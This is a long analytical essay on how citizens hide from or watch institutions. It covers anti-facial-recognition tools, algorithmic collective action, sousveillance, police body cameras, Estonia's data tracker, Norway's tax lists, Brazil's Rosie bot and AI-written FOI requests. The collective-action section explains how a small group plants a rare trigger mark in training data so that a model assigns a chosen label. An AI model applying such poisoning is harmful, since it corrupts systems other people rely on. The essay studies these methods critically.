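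*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested two versions of Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photos of 530 celebrities. An older model misidentified 55 to 77 percent of the photos of people who had used the tools, compared with 8 percent for everyone else. But the tools were public, so the researchers could run them on other people's photos and train the model to ignore the changes. It then did no worse on people who had used the tools than on anyone else. The researchers also built a detector that spotted altered photos almost perfectly, which could draw attention to people who were trying to avoid it.

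A company could defeat Fawkes without ever having heard of it, by waiting for a newer recognition model. One published in March 2021, eight months after Fawkes was released, wasn't fooled by it.

The company has this advantage because it can choose a new way to train its model years after copying a photo, while the user can't change the copy. Faces change slowly, so old photos remain useful, and the alterations have to fool every future model. Updating the tool doesn't help much either. The newer version of Fawkes fooled one model every time, but when a user had altered half their photos with the old version and half with the new one, the same model was wrong only 6 percent of the time. Most people also already have unaltered photos online, and even one can greatly weaken the protection.

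When someone covers their face in front of a police camera, the police have already installed their facial recognition model, so the person hiding can adapt to it.

These tests had only one person hiding at a time, which may have made the company's task easier. On the other hand, they counted only the model's first guess, and the police might be satisfied with a list of 50 suspects. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws against intrusive facial recognition, and that the tools may do harm by encouraging cautious people to post photos they would otherwise keep private.

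Artists have had similar trouble. Tools such as Glaze and Nightshade alter pictures so that image generators can't easily learn from them. In 2025 one team showed that simple steps such as enlarging an image could defeat this kind of protection. Another presented LightShed, a program that detects the alterations and removes them.

### Changing what a model learns

A small group that coordinates can greatly change what a model learns from thousands of people, though one person acting alone can do little. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments on a model trained on 25,000 freelancers' CVs to tag them with skills. A simulated group inserted an unusual dash after every 20 words of their CVs and labelled those CVs with a skill they had chosen. With fewer than 125 altered CVs, under 0.5 percent of the total, the model learned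 to give that skill to almost any CV with the dash.

The group can be so small because hardly anyone else uses the mark. Let *α* be the group's share of the data and *ξ* the share of ordinary CVs that already have the mark. If the model makes the best possible predictions from its data, the group's success rate is at least:

1 − *ξ*(1 − *α*)/*α*

If one ordinary CV in 1,000 has the mark, a group that makes up 1 percent of the data will succeed at least 90 percent of the time.

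Real freelancers may not control the labels. When the group could change only the text, it had to alter about 10 percent of the CVs that already had the chosen skill, or 1 to 5 percent of all CVs. Even then, it couldn't reliably make that skill the model's top prediction.

A group can also train a model to ignore something, such as a demographic trait, which comes closer to making people hard to read. This takes more knowledge, because members have to estimate what the model would predict without the trait, which they can do by pooling their data. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) finds that larger groups make better estimates, so larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

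Later experiments support the idea that small groups can have large effects. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), fans who controlled as few as 60 playlists chose where to place a song in them, and got a music service's model to recommend it up to 25 times as often as it appeared in the training data. Other recommendations barely changed.

But coordination is difficult. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that when members follow instructions badly, a group's success rate can fall from 100 percent to just under 60. A group twice as large but with four times as many mistakes may do worse than the smaller one. Other groups can also interfere. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group that nearly always succeeded alone sometimes succeeded only about 25 percent of the time when a second group was active. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic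 Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas that let each group estimate its chances of success while knowing only part of what the others are doing.

People also have a reason to let others do the work. Suppose joining costs *c*, success is worth *S*, and outsiders get a share *γ* of the benefit anyway. Hardt and colleagues show that joining pays only if:

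*S* > *c*/(1 − *γ*)

If joining costs 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, the group has to reach a success level of 0.4 before anyone gains by joining, so a union, for example, may have to pay the first members to take part.

*Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) points out that most of this research assumes the institution trains its model on data the group can change. Welfare claimants can't do this when an agency trains a model on its own case files. Workers can sometimes influence a finished system, though. In the #DeclineNow campaign, drivers for the delivery company DoorDash agreed to reject badly paid orders so that its algorithm would raise the pay. This is more like a strike than a disguise, and nobody has to give false information. By contrast, a freelancer who uses a secret dash to get a skill tag may take work from someone who actually has the skill.

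### Who can hide, and who pays for it

Privacy tools protect both dissidents and tax evaders. Alston and Carugati observe that a woman who doesn't want the state to read her messages may still want it to find an abducted child and tax the income that other people conceal. If some people hide their income, everyone else has to pay more tax or accept worse services.

People who hide can still benefit from information that others provide. A patient who keeps her medical records out of research can still get treatments developed using other people's records. During the census case, West Germany's interior minister, Friedrich Zimmermann, warned that a state that couldn't count its citizens would have to give up on social policy. He was exaggerating to defend a badly written law, but the Federal Constitutional Court agreed that a welfare state needs good statistics. Bavaria alone had more than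 100 legal provisions that referred to population figures, so a town where many people refused to be counted could have been worse off.

Poor people usually have the least chance to hide. A family on benefits can encrypt its messages, but it still has to tell the welfare office what it earns, what it pays in rent and who lives in the home. If it withholds any of this, it may lose its benefits. These defences tend to be weakest for the people who most need them, since claimants are among those whom automated systems have treated worst.

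People also learn nothing about an institution by hiding from it. Encrypted phones would not have helped Dutch parents find out which document was missing from their file, or helped Australians find out that government lawyers had doubted that their debts were legal. To learn such things, people have to get hold of records, question officials or film them at work. The census boycott is a partial exception, since the campaign against the census ended with a ruling that officials must tell people more about the data they hold. But people won that ruling by bringing complaints in court under their own names.

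## Watching the watchers: reciprocal transparency and sousveillance

People who can't hide from an institution can try to watch it in return. The best-known case for doing so is *The Transparent Society* (1998), by the science fiction writer David Brin. In the opening chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, Brin imagines two cities with cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In one, only the police can view the cameras. In the other, anyone can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters. An officer who arrests a shoplifter there takes care to follow the rules, because strangers may be watching her.

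David Brin thinks the only choice is between a society where a few people can watch everyone else and one where everyone can watch each other. Cameras keep getting smaller and cheaper, so a ban would stop ordinary people from using them while the police, the rich and some criminals continued in secret. He therefore wants reciprocal transparency, in which whoever can see others can also be seen by them. His deeper reason is that criticism is the only reliable way to correct mistakes, and powerful people avoid it when they can.

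The spread of Flock's licence-plate cameras suggests that Brin was right about the technology, but he underrated what the law can do. A hidden camera may escape a ban, but an agency needs staff, agreements and paperwork to pass on thousands of tax records, and American judges have stopped one such transfer.

### Taking a camera into a shop

Sousveillance, from the French for "under" and "watch", is when people record those who hold authority over them. In *Sousveillance*, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) describe five street performances from 2001 in which people wore cameras and displays around the shops of a large Canadian city. People in the street mostly enjoyed seeing themselves on the displays. Shop staff and guards often objected, especially in places with more cameras of their own, such as casinos and jewellery shops.

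Staff cared a lot about whether the person wearing the camera had chosen to film. If the wearer refused to stop, the argument escalated. If the wearer said an employer required the camera, or that it was screwed on and couldn't be removed, most guards let the matter drop. Shops made similar excuses for their own cameras. Managers said head office had ordered them, and head offices said insurers required them. When performers secretly filmed staff and asked about the dark domes on the ceiling, staff at one shop said the domes were temperature sensors, and staff at another said they were light fittings.

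These performances were closer to street theatre than to experiments. The performers interpreted the reactions themselves and didn't report how many people objected. Mann and colleagues also warn that if everyone records everyone, the result may serve whoever already has power, because people will have accepted constant recording as normal.

### Whether equal information helps the weaker side

In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier raised a similar worry as an objection to Brin. He describes a police officer who asks someone for identification. With the person's name, the officer can search databases, open a file on them or add them to a watch list. The person can ask for the officer's name in return, but can do almost nothing with it.

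Schneier suggests treating someone's existing power as an exponent on the value of their information. Suppose *I* units of information are worth *I* to an ordinary person but *I*² to a police department. If both go from two units to three, the value rises from 2 to 3 for the person and from 4 to 9 for the department. The conclusion is built into the formula, but the example shows how an equal exchange could leave the weaker side further behind.

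In *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, Brin replies that people can gain power by joining together in unions, campaign groups or crowds that organize by phone. He adds that secrecy helps the powerful even more than openness does. He compares privacy to eating in a restaurant, where diners rarely eavesdrop because others would see them leaning over. If paper screens separated the tables, snoops could listen unnoticed.

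Schneier and Brin disagree less than their titles suggest. Schneier wants cameras on the police and in offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists. He cites Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005. A detective swore that he had never questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the questioning on an MP3 player. Prosecutors then offered Crespo seven years instead of 15 and charged the detective with perjury. Schneier objects only to making ordinary people more open in exchange. Brin answers that somebody has to decide who counts as powerful, and that the powerful will make sure they decide it themselves.

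The restaurant works because the diners are roughly equal and can see who is looking. Nobody can see an official searching a database unless the search is recorded. Much therefore depends on who makes the record and who controls access to it, and these differ across four real arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who makes the record | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Police body cameras | The police | The police, and others if the law or a court allows |
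| Bystanders' videos | Members of the public | Whoever the person filming chooses |
| Estonia's data tracker | The agency that holds the data | The person whose data it is |
| Norway's tax lists | The tax authority | Any adult who logs in, and journalists |

### Police body cameras

American police forces quickly adopted body cameras after bystanders filmed several police shootings. Supporters hoped that both officers and the people they dealt with would behave better on camera. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) tested this on 2,224 officers in Washington, D.C. A lottery assigned cameras to 1,189 of them, and the researchers published their analysis plan before they obtained the results. The main comparison covers the 1,922 officers who worked in the city's seven police districts.

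| Outcome per 1,000 officers per year | Estimated effect of cameras | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of force | +74 | 87 |
| Complaints from the public | +57 | 41 |
| Arrests for disorderly conduct | −128 | 277 |

None of these effects is distinguishable from zero. The result for force is compatible with anything from about 97 fewer uses to 245 more. The researchers also found no significant effect in any of the seven districts, or on whether prosecutors pursued the charges.

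The officers did use the cameras. Those who had one uploaded about 665 videos a year, compared with 14 for the others. About a third of calls involved officers from both groups, but force and complaints didn't fall in both groups when the cameras arrived, as they should have if being recorded by a colleague made officers without cameras behave better. The cameras also made no difference at night, when fewer bystanders are filming, which suggests that the lack of effect wasn't because bystanders' phones had already made officers careful.

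Officers reported their own use of force, and this weakness is harder to dismiss. If the cameras made them report a larger share of incidents, actual force could have fallen without the figures showing it. Yokum and colleagues think a large hidden effect is unlikely. In earlier trials, force rose at some sites and fell at others, and some researchers blame the rises on officers who chose when to record.

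The trial measured what happens when police record themselves and keep the recordings, which isn't quite what Brin had in mind. The officers with cameras produced about 145,000 hours of footage a year, at more than 11 minutes a video. Watching it all would take about 80 people working full time, so an officer can safely assume that nobody will look at a given recording unless someone complains.

Even when a police camera records an incident, the police may not release the footage. A 2016 North Carolina law requires a court order before the public can have a copy. In 2014, a Chicago officer shot 17-year-old Laquan McDonald 16 times, and police reports described McDonald as threatening officers with a knife. A camera in a police car had recorded him walking away. The city withheld the video for 13 months, until a journalist won a freedom of information case. Prosecutors charged the officer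 with murder on the day the city released it.

Police footage can be very useful once an outsider has the power to demand it. In November 2025, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, compared immigration agents' reports with recordings from their own body cameras and found that the two often didn't match. One recording showed an agent asking ChatGPT to write a report from a brief description and a few pictures. Ellis restricted the agents' use of force, but an appeals court soon put her order on hold, calling it too broad.

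### Filming immigration officers

Bystanders keep their own recordings, so an agency can't withhold them. When the Trump administration sent immigration officers into American cities in 2025 and 2026, residents followed the officers, filmed them with phones, and warned each other in group chats.

In January 2026 federal agents in Minneapolis killed two American citizens, and videos cast doubt on the official account both times. After an ICE agent shot Renee Good in her car, the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, said Good had tried to run officers over. Videos appeared to show the car turning away from the agent as he fired. Less than three weeks later, Border Patrol agents shot Alex Pretti, a nurse who had been filming them. The Department of Homeland Security said he had approached agents with a handgun. Videos showed him holding a phone, and appeared to show that before anyone fired,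 an agent took away a gun he had been carrying.

Without the videos, the public would have had only the agents' account. The Border Patrol commander in charge left the city within days of Pretti's death. But Minnesota's investigators said federal officials had kept them away from evidence, so the people with the best video didn't have the power to finish the investigation.

People who film officers also take risks. Most federal appeals courts recognize a right to record the police in public, but Noem had described filming agents as a form of violence. ICE officers carry an app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a face with government photographs. Nicole Cleland, an observer in Minneapolis, said in a court declaration that an agent had addressed her by name and told her he had facial recognition. A few days later the government cancelled her membership of a scheme that speeds travellers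 through border checks. She couldn't prove that the two events were connected, which is part of why such treatment is hard to challenge.

The government also pursued observers online. The Department of Homeland Security demanded that Meta identify the people behind accounts that reported ICE sightings in a Pennsylvania county, then withdrew the demand when civil liberties lawyers challenged it. The FBI's director said he had opened an investigation into the Minneapolis group chats.

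These encounters closely resembled Schneier's example of the police officer. An agent who photographed an observer might get a name and a file, while an observer filming a masked agent often couldn't get even a name. As agencies link more of their records, they learn more from each face they identify. Brin's reply also held up in part, since a crowd with phones was much harder to discredit than a single witness.

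### Estonia's data tracker

An Estonian can use the data tracker to check which officials have looked at her records, without having to film anyone. The officials can't tell whether she has checked, so she runs almost no risk.

But the agencies supply the log themselves. According to the Information System Authority, each database owner has to build its own connection to the tracker. Under the bill to extend the tracker, the state would check whether databases had connected (explanatory memorandum, *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*, 2026). Checking that a database is connected is easier than checking that it reports every search.

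The tracker can also miss some uses of data. Estonian agencies exchange data over a network called X-Road, so searches by other agencies are fairly easy to log. But an official who opens a record in his own agency's system doesn't need the network. In *Arvamuse avaldamine avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamis-kavatsusele* (2025), a letter to the justice minister, the finance ministry's IT centre argued that the tracker should also cover officials' searches within their own agencies. That seems right, since a nosy official can most easily look up a neighbour in the system he uses every day.

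Automatic transfers are harder for the tracker to cover. The tax board tells the Health Insurance Fund who has a job, because employment gives people health cover. Nobody looks anyone up, so there may be no search to log. The tracker also can't show what an official did with a record after reading it. An entry labelled "benefit check" looks the same whether a caseworker read the file or a model used it to calculate a fraud score.

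### Norway's tax lists

Norway has let people see each other's incomes since the nineteenth century. For most of that time they had to visit the local tax office and look in a book that was available for three weeks a year. In 2001 newspapers put the lists online, and anyone could look up a neighbour in seconds. Mann and colleagues call such watching between equals "coveillance". But Skatteetaten, the Norwegian tax authority, says in *Search the tax lists* that parliament wants the lists public so that society can check how the authority assesses people.

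Publishing incomes seems to have made people more honest with the state. If a builder with a big house declares a tiny income, his neighbours may wonder why, and one of them may report him. *Taxes on the Internet* (Bø, Slemrod and Thoresen, 2015) examined what happened after the lists of incomes went online in 2001. According to the 2013 working paper, the study compared 31 municipalities where printed copies had already been sold with 106 where people had rarely seen the lists. Reported income among business owners rose by about 3 percent more in the second group. The municipalities may have differed in other ways, and some of the increase could come from less legal tax avoidance rather than less evasion.

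The lists also made poorer people less happy relative to richer ones. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians grew by 29 percent after 2001, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent. The change was concentrated among people likely to have internet access, and nothing similar happened in Germany. By 2007, 40 percent of Norwegian adults had used the lists, mostly to look up people they knew. One app ranked users' Facebook friends by income, and the press reported that children bullied classmates from poor families.

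The government first made people log in to search. In 2011, 709,000 people made 13 million searches, about 18 each. In 2014, it began telling people who had looked them up, and searches fell by 88 percent. Perez-Truglia notes that nearly as many people logged in as before, but most now came to see who had searched for them. People can still look up as many as 500 others a month, and each person they look up can see the searcher's name, year of birth and postal area.

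This is reciprocal transparency working much as Brin hoped. People could see who had looked up their income, and most people stopped looking. But the rule protects a cabinet minister as much as a cleaner. A tenant who wants to check whether a councillor's declared income could have paid for his new house has to let him know that she looked. Perez-Truglia warns that the rule can discourage legitimate searches like hers. Skatteetaten partly avoids this problem by giving journalists their own copies of the lists, under an agreement on how they may use them.

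### What reciprocity needs

The institution has to be unable to change the record quietly. When an agency keeps its own log, one solution is to give every entry a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the entry and from the fingerprint before it:

*hₙ* = H(*eₙ*, *hₙ*₋₁)

Here *eₙ* is the new entry, *hₙ*₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is a function that gives a completely different result if anything in the entry changes. If an official later alters entry 40, its fingerprint and every later one change. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest fingerprint can tell that somebody has tampered with the log. Estonia has used this kind of protection for health records. The method can't reveal an unlogged search, so the system also has to refuse to open a record until it has logged the search.

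People who look also need protection from those they look at. Norway's 88 percent is a rare measurement of how strongly people react to losing their anonymity, and most of those people had only embarrassment to fear. People who film armed officers have much more to fear, which is a good reason to make reciprocity lopsided, as Schneier wants, so that people learn which officials searched for them but officials don't learn who checked. Brin asks who counts as powerful, and a workable answer here is to apply rules to roles instead of people. People could record a police officer on duty, but at home she would have the same privacy as any other citizen. Her badge number would let a complaints body identify her without telling strangers where she lives.

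An official who misuses power faces consequences only if somebody records it, somebody outside the agency sees the record, and a body with the power to punish then acts. Suppose the chances of these steps are 30, 5 and 30 percent, each given the one before. Misconduct would then have consequences in about one case in 220. Body cameras might raise the first figure to 90 percent, which would triple a violent officer's chance of facing consequences, but only to about one in 74. If half the recordings also reached an independent reviewer, that chance would be about one in seven.

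## Whether AI can help citizens read institutions

Most police footage goes unwatched because nobody has the time, and laws, budgets, contracts and court files often go unread for the same reason. AI could change this, because the models that profile strangers cheaply can also read a city's contracts, and a citizen can run them as easily as an agency can. Institutions could already pay staff to read such documents, but most citizens couldn't, so cheaper reading may help citizens more.

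### Rosie and the lunch receipts

Members of Brazil's lower house can reclaim up to about $15,000 a month for meals, flights, fuel and other costs. Staff receive some 20,000 receipts a month and check them by hand. In 2016 three friends raised money from 1,286 people for a project called Operação Serenata de Amor, named partly after a chocolate, and built a program called Rosie to look for improper claims. It works in five steps:

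1. **Gather.** Rosie collects the claims that Congress publishes, along with official data on the companies that issued the receipts.
2. **Extract.** It picks out details such as the date, the amount and the supplier.
3. **Compare.** Rosie's makers had studied the rules, thought of ways to get around them, and written tests for the traces that cheating would leave. One test looks for a politician who seems to have been in two places at once.
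4. **Flag.** Rosie marks suspicious claims and puts them on a public website.
5. **Check.** People look at the receipt and decide whether to ask the politician about it.

In about six months, Rosie flagged more than 8,000 claims. The team reported 629 of them, involving 216 of the 513 deputies, according to *Empowering political participation through artificial intelligence*. Fewer than 8 percent of the flags led to a report. That percentage shows how much work the software left for people, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because some of the unreported claims may also have broken the rules.

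Getting officials to respond was harder. *Citizens and Their Bots That Sniff Corruption* (Odilla and Veloso, 2024) describes how volunteers spent five days in January 2017 checking claims and sent 587 information requests about 971 of them. The requests overwhelmed the small department that handled reimbursements, which started sending a standard reply telling the group to ask the politicians directly. The group got 62 answers. It then turned to the audit court and prosecutors, and learned that they would investigate only losses above 10,000 or 76,000 reais, depending on the case, which is far more than a padded lunch bill.

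One of the makers then set Rosie up to name politicians on Twitter, and some of them paid money back. The World Bank's *Rosie the Robot*, written by two people who worked on the project, reports that deputies' spending on meals fell by about 10 percent after Rosie arrived. This is the group's own estimate, and Brazil's corruption scandals in those years may also have made deputies more careful.

The effect faded as Twitter's rules stopped Rosie from tagging politicians and fewer people responded to its posts. By July 2021, regular donations covered only 62 percent of the modest amount the project needed each month. Rosie stopped posting in November 2022, and few followers noticed. A similar group, OPS, uses software to collect data but deliberately leaves much of the checking to volunteers. It calculates that politicians have repaid 6.22 million reais after its audits, and some of its findings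 led to convictions. Odilla and Veloso conclude that open data and reporting channels aren't enough if the authorities don't act on what citizens find.

Officials build such tools too. In *Bots against corruption*, Odilla (2023) studied 31 Brazilian anti-corruption AI projects and found that civil servants in law enforcement agencies had made some of them. These civil servants don't have to persuade an outside body to read their findings, but the public may not be able to see those findings.

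### Reading bills and tax codes

An ordinary language model can now do much of the reading of official documents that once required building a program like Rosie. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) used language models to search 12 countries for public services where AI might have caused a surge in requests. The models named 2,288 candidates and gathered evidence on them. People reviewed the cases, and 84 met all the criteria. To guard against invented sources, the researchers took web addresses from the search records instead of letting the models write them. A team of three would have struggled to cover so many bureaucracies without AI.

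Models are less reliable at explaining why a law exists. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models the contents of 15 Romanian bills and asked them to write the official justification for each. Another AI model scored each result from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the real justification.

| Model | Overall closeness | Agreement on facts |
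|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.63 | 4.40 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4.63 | 4.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.64 | 4.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The models did well on routine bills, such as those that put an EU directive into national law. When a bill arose from something peculiar to Romanian politics, they made up plausible reasons. Claude Haiku often gave the right kind of argument but supported it with invented article numbers or wrong dates. Newer models would probably score higher. But citizens most need explanations of the unusual bills, and a perfect score would only mean that a model had reproduced the official case for a bill. For the "Asbestos Transparency Act", such an explanation would have left out the companies behind it.

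Tax law may be a better use for AI, because a taxpayer mostly wants to know what the rules allow. Econlib's *AI vs the Rent Seekers* gives the example of Germany, where tax law is so complicated that people pay consultants to deal with it, so consultants have a reason to lobby against simplifying it. If AI could handle the rules at a fraction of the cost, consultants would lose income, and with it some of their power to block reform. The essay predicts that they will fight back by asking for a law that requires a certified human to approve every AI-written return.

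Such a law would protect consultants' incomes, but it might also protect taxpayers from invented article numbers. It's also unclear whether cheap advice would simplify taxes. Legislators may feel free to add more rules if software can deal with them, and rich people's advisers can use the same models to look for loopholes. The benefit to people with small claims is more certain. Someone who is owed a €150 refund won't pay a consultant €200 to get it, but might spend ten minutes with a chatbot.

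### What the model can't see, and who controls it

However well a model reads, it can read only what an institution has released. *Government transparency hits new record low* (Democracy for Sale, 2025) reports that British departments and agencies answered 57 percent of information requests in full in 2010, but only 29 percent in 2024.

An AI model may also lack the document that matters. Raman's *The Rhetoric and Reality of Transparency* describes a dispute over about three acres in the Indian town of Marakkanam. A man from a dominant caste held a title to the land, while Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste system, said it had been common forest. They repeatedly asked the Forest Department for its old survey maps and got evasive replies. In 2006 someone attacked their leader, allegedly to stop the requests. A model given only the title would have identified the man as the owner.

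People who rely on a model also depend on the company that makes it. Lucau and Voicu point out that a politician can judge a human adviser by track record and political ties, but can't inspect what a company trained its model on. They cite research finding that most commercial models lean left on political tests, though they think a model's ignorance of local politics is the greater danger. The company can also change the model, raise its price or withdraw it, and the government may be one of its customers. Rosie depended on Twitter in a similar way.

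Civic groups can reduce this dependence by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. The three Llama models in the Romanian test are open-weight, and they scored lower than the others. A group that wants independence may therefore have to accept more mistakes, at least for a while. It can also ask models from several companies the same question, though their training data may have the same gaps.

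In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) would go much further and give every citizen an AI agent that reads each bill and votes on it according to that citizen's views. Lavi admits that propaganda could sway the agents, and worries that a few powerful people control the technology. People who had stopped reading bills would also find it hard to notice if their agents voted against their wishes.

### When everyone can write to the government

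AI also makes it easier to send requests and complaints. mySociety, a British charity that helps people contact public bodies, welcomes this in principle but acknowledges in *New ICO guidance* (2026) that it has put a greater burden on authorities. Schmitz and colleagues call the result "agentic flooding". In 87 percent of their 84 cases, people used AI to write text and did the rest themselves. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blame AI for a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

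Schmitz and colleagues don't claim to show that AI caused these surges, and some began before ChatGPT came out in 2022. They do argue that so many officials in different countries are unlikely to have made the same mistake. But officials with a backlog have a reason to blame something other than their own office, and they may all have read the same news stories about AI.

British government bodies received a record 94,526 freedom of information requests in 2025, up 14 percent in a year, as Markson (2026) reports in *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*. Requests to the main departments rose by 21 percent, and Rosenbaum (2026), in *Asking for more*, thinks AI was probably one cause. But the official *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026) show that requests in the first three months of 2026 were 10 percent lower than a year earlier. People probably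 didn't use AI less in 2026, so something else must also affect the numbers.

Officials' complaints about the content of requests are easier to connect to AI. Practitioners told Britain's information regulator, the ICO, that AI-written requests tend to be long, repetitive and too broad, according to its *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. Some requests may cite rulings that don't exist. The regulator says such requests are generally still valid, though an authority may refuse those made only to disrupt its work. It also says the prompts officials type into AI tools count as official records if the authority holds them. So people can ask to see the prompts behind an AI-written letter.

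A person can now write a request in a minute, but American agencies still spend about $400 on each one they close. If an office can't answer more requests than before, the number of useful requests it answers in a month is:

*U* = *K* × *s*

Here *K* is the number of requests the office can handle and *s* is the share that are useful. Suppose an office can handle 1,000 requests a month and receives 1,000, of which 400 are useful. Then AI doubles requests to 2,000, of which 600 are useful. If the office takes them as they come, it will answer 300 useful requests a month instead of 400, even though it receives more of them. AI helps only if it raises the share of requests that are useful or the number the office can handle.

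Governments can respond quickly by making it harder to ask. Australia has considered bringing back fees for information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. Fees deter poor people most. Schmitz and colleagues recommend investing in digital identity, which would let an agency limit how many requests each person makes. But digital identity also makes citizens more legible to the institution they are trying to read. Norway's tax lists showed how strongly people react to losing their anonymity.

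In 21 of the 84 cases, agencies introduced their own AI tools, for example to sort public comments. This could speed up answers, but it could also mean that one AI writes a complaint, another replies, and no official learns that people are unhappy.

Officials can also overwhelm people with text. Long before chatbots, some Indians who requested information received what Raman calls an "avalanche of irrelevant information". AI makes this easier, and disclosure laws already give officials little reason to be brief. There is only weak evidence that officials already use AI this way, but better evidence that they use it to write records they should write themselves, as the immigration agent in Chicago did. A citizen can ask a model to summarize a long document, but she can't easily check the summary without reading the document.

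### The lesson of Bhoomi

In the early 2000s the Indian state of Karnataka computerized its rural land records in a project called Bhoomi. Before then, farmers waited 3 to 30 days for a copy of a record and paid bribes of 100 to 2,000 rupees, according to CSI-SIGeGov, an e-government group within the Computer Society of India. Afterwards they could get a printed copy from a kiosk in any of 177 offices. The state government commissioned a survey from the Public Affairs Centre, an independent group. The survey found that Bhoomi saved time and reduced errors and bribes, according to DQ Week's *Bhoomi project earns top marks*.

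Solomon Benjamin and colleagues found a very different effect around Bangalore, where land was becoming valuable. Companies and better-off people used the records to take land from the poor, according to a summary of the study by Michael Gurstein, a critic of open data, in *No good deed goes unpunished* (2010). They paid lawyers and surveyors to challenge titles, looked for mistakes in the documents, and worked out whom to bribe. The poor could see the same records but couldn't afford to use them this way.

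Bhoomi also changed which claims to land counted. LSE's *Property and politics in globalising Bangalore* (2013) summarizes research by Raman and Benjamin, who report that large developers had lobbied for digital titles because unclear ownership made it hard to assemble big sites. The project's chief architect credited its success to reducing the kinds of tenure from more than 1,500 to 256. Many other records that people had relied on, such as agreements witnessed by village councillors, no longer counted in court. Very small farmers were among those who lost out, much as people with customary rights had when European states drew up their land registers.

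Both findings may be right, because the survey measured how easily people could get a document, while Benjamin and colleagues looked at who ended up with the land. Their fieldwork shows how richer people could exploit the records, but not how often this happened across Karnataka. *Going Digital* (Deininger and Goyal, 2012), a study of the neighbouring state of Andhra Pradesh, compared 387 registry offices that moved to computers at different times. After computerization, lending rose modestly in urban areas but not in rural ones.

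AI would have given Karnataka's farmers some of the skill they lacked, since a model could have explained a title and drafted an objection for almost nothing. But they would still have needed money for a surveyor and a court case, and developers could have used AI to search every title in the district for weaknesses. Rosie was less open to this kind of abuse because it read the expenses of powerful people. Land records mostly describe ordinary people, so making the records easier to read can expose those people as well as the powerful.

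### What would show a net gain

To show whether an AI tool leaves citizens better off, a test has to measure outcomes, not the number of documents the tool reads or the claims it flags. A good test would resemble Brazil's audit lottery. Researchers could randomly choose towns to receive an AI tool that reads council contracts, along with someone to check its findings, and compare these towns with others over several years. If the tool worked, the chosen towns should pay less for similar roads or recover more misspent money. For a tool that helps people appeal benefit decisions, the best measures would be how many wrongful refusals the agency reversed and how long people waited.

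Researchers would also need to compare poor and rich users, since an average gain could hide a repeat of Bhoomi's unequal effects. They should count the harm to people wrongly accused because of the tool and to those who could no longer get an answer because of the flood of requests. They should also account for the institution's own use of AI. If claimants win twice as many appeals but the agency uses AI to issue four times as many wrongful debts, claimants are worse off.

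Sometimes a comparison group already exists. Rosie began with the lower house and didn't cover the Senate. If it caused the fall in deputies' meal spending, senators' meal spending should have fallen less.
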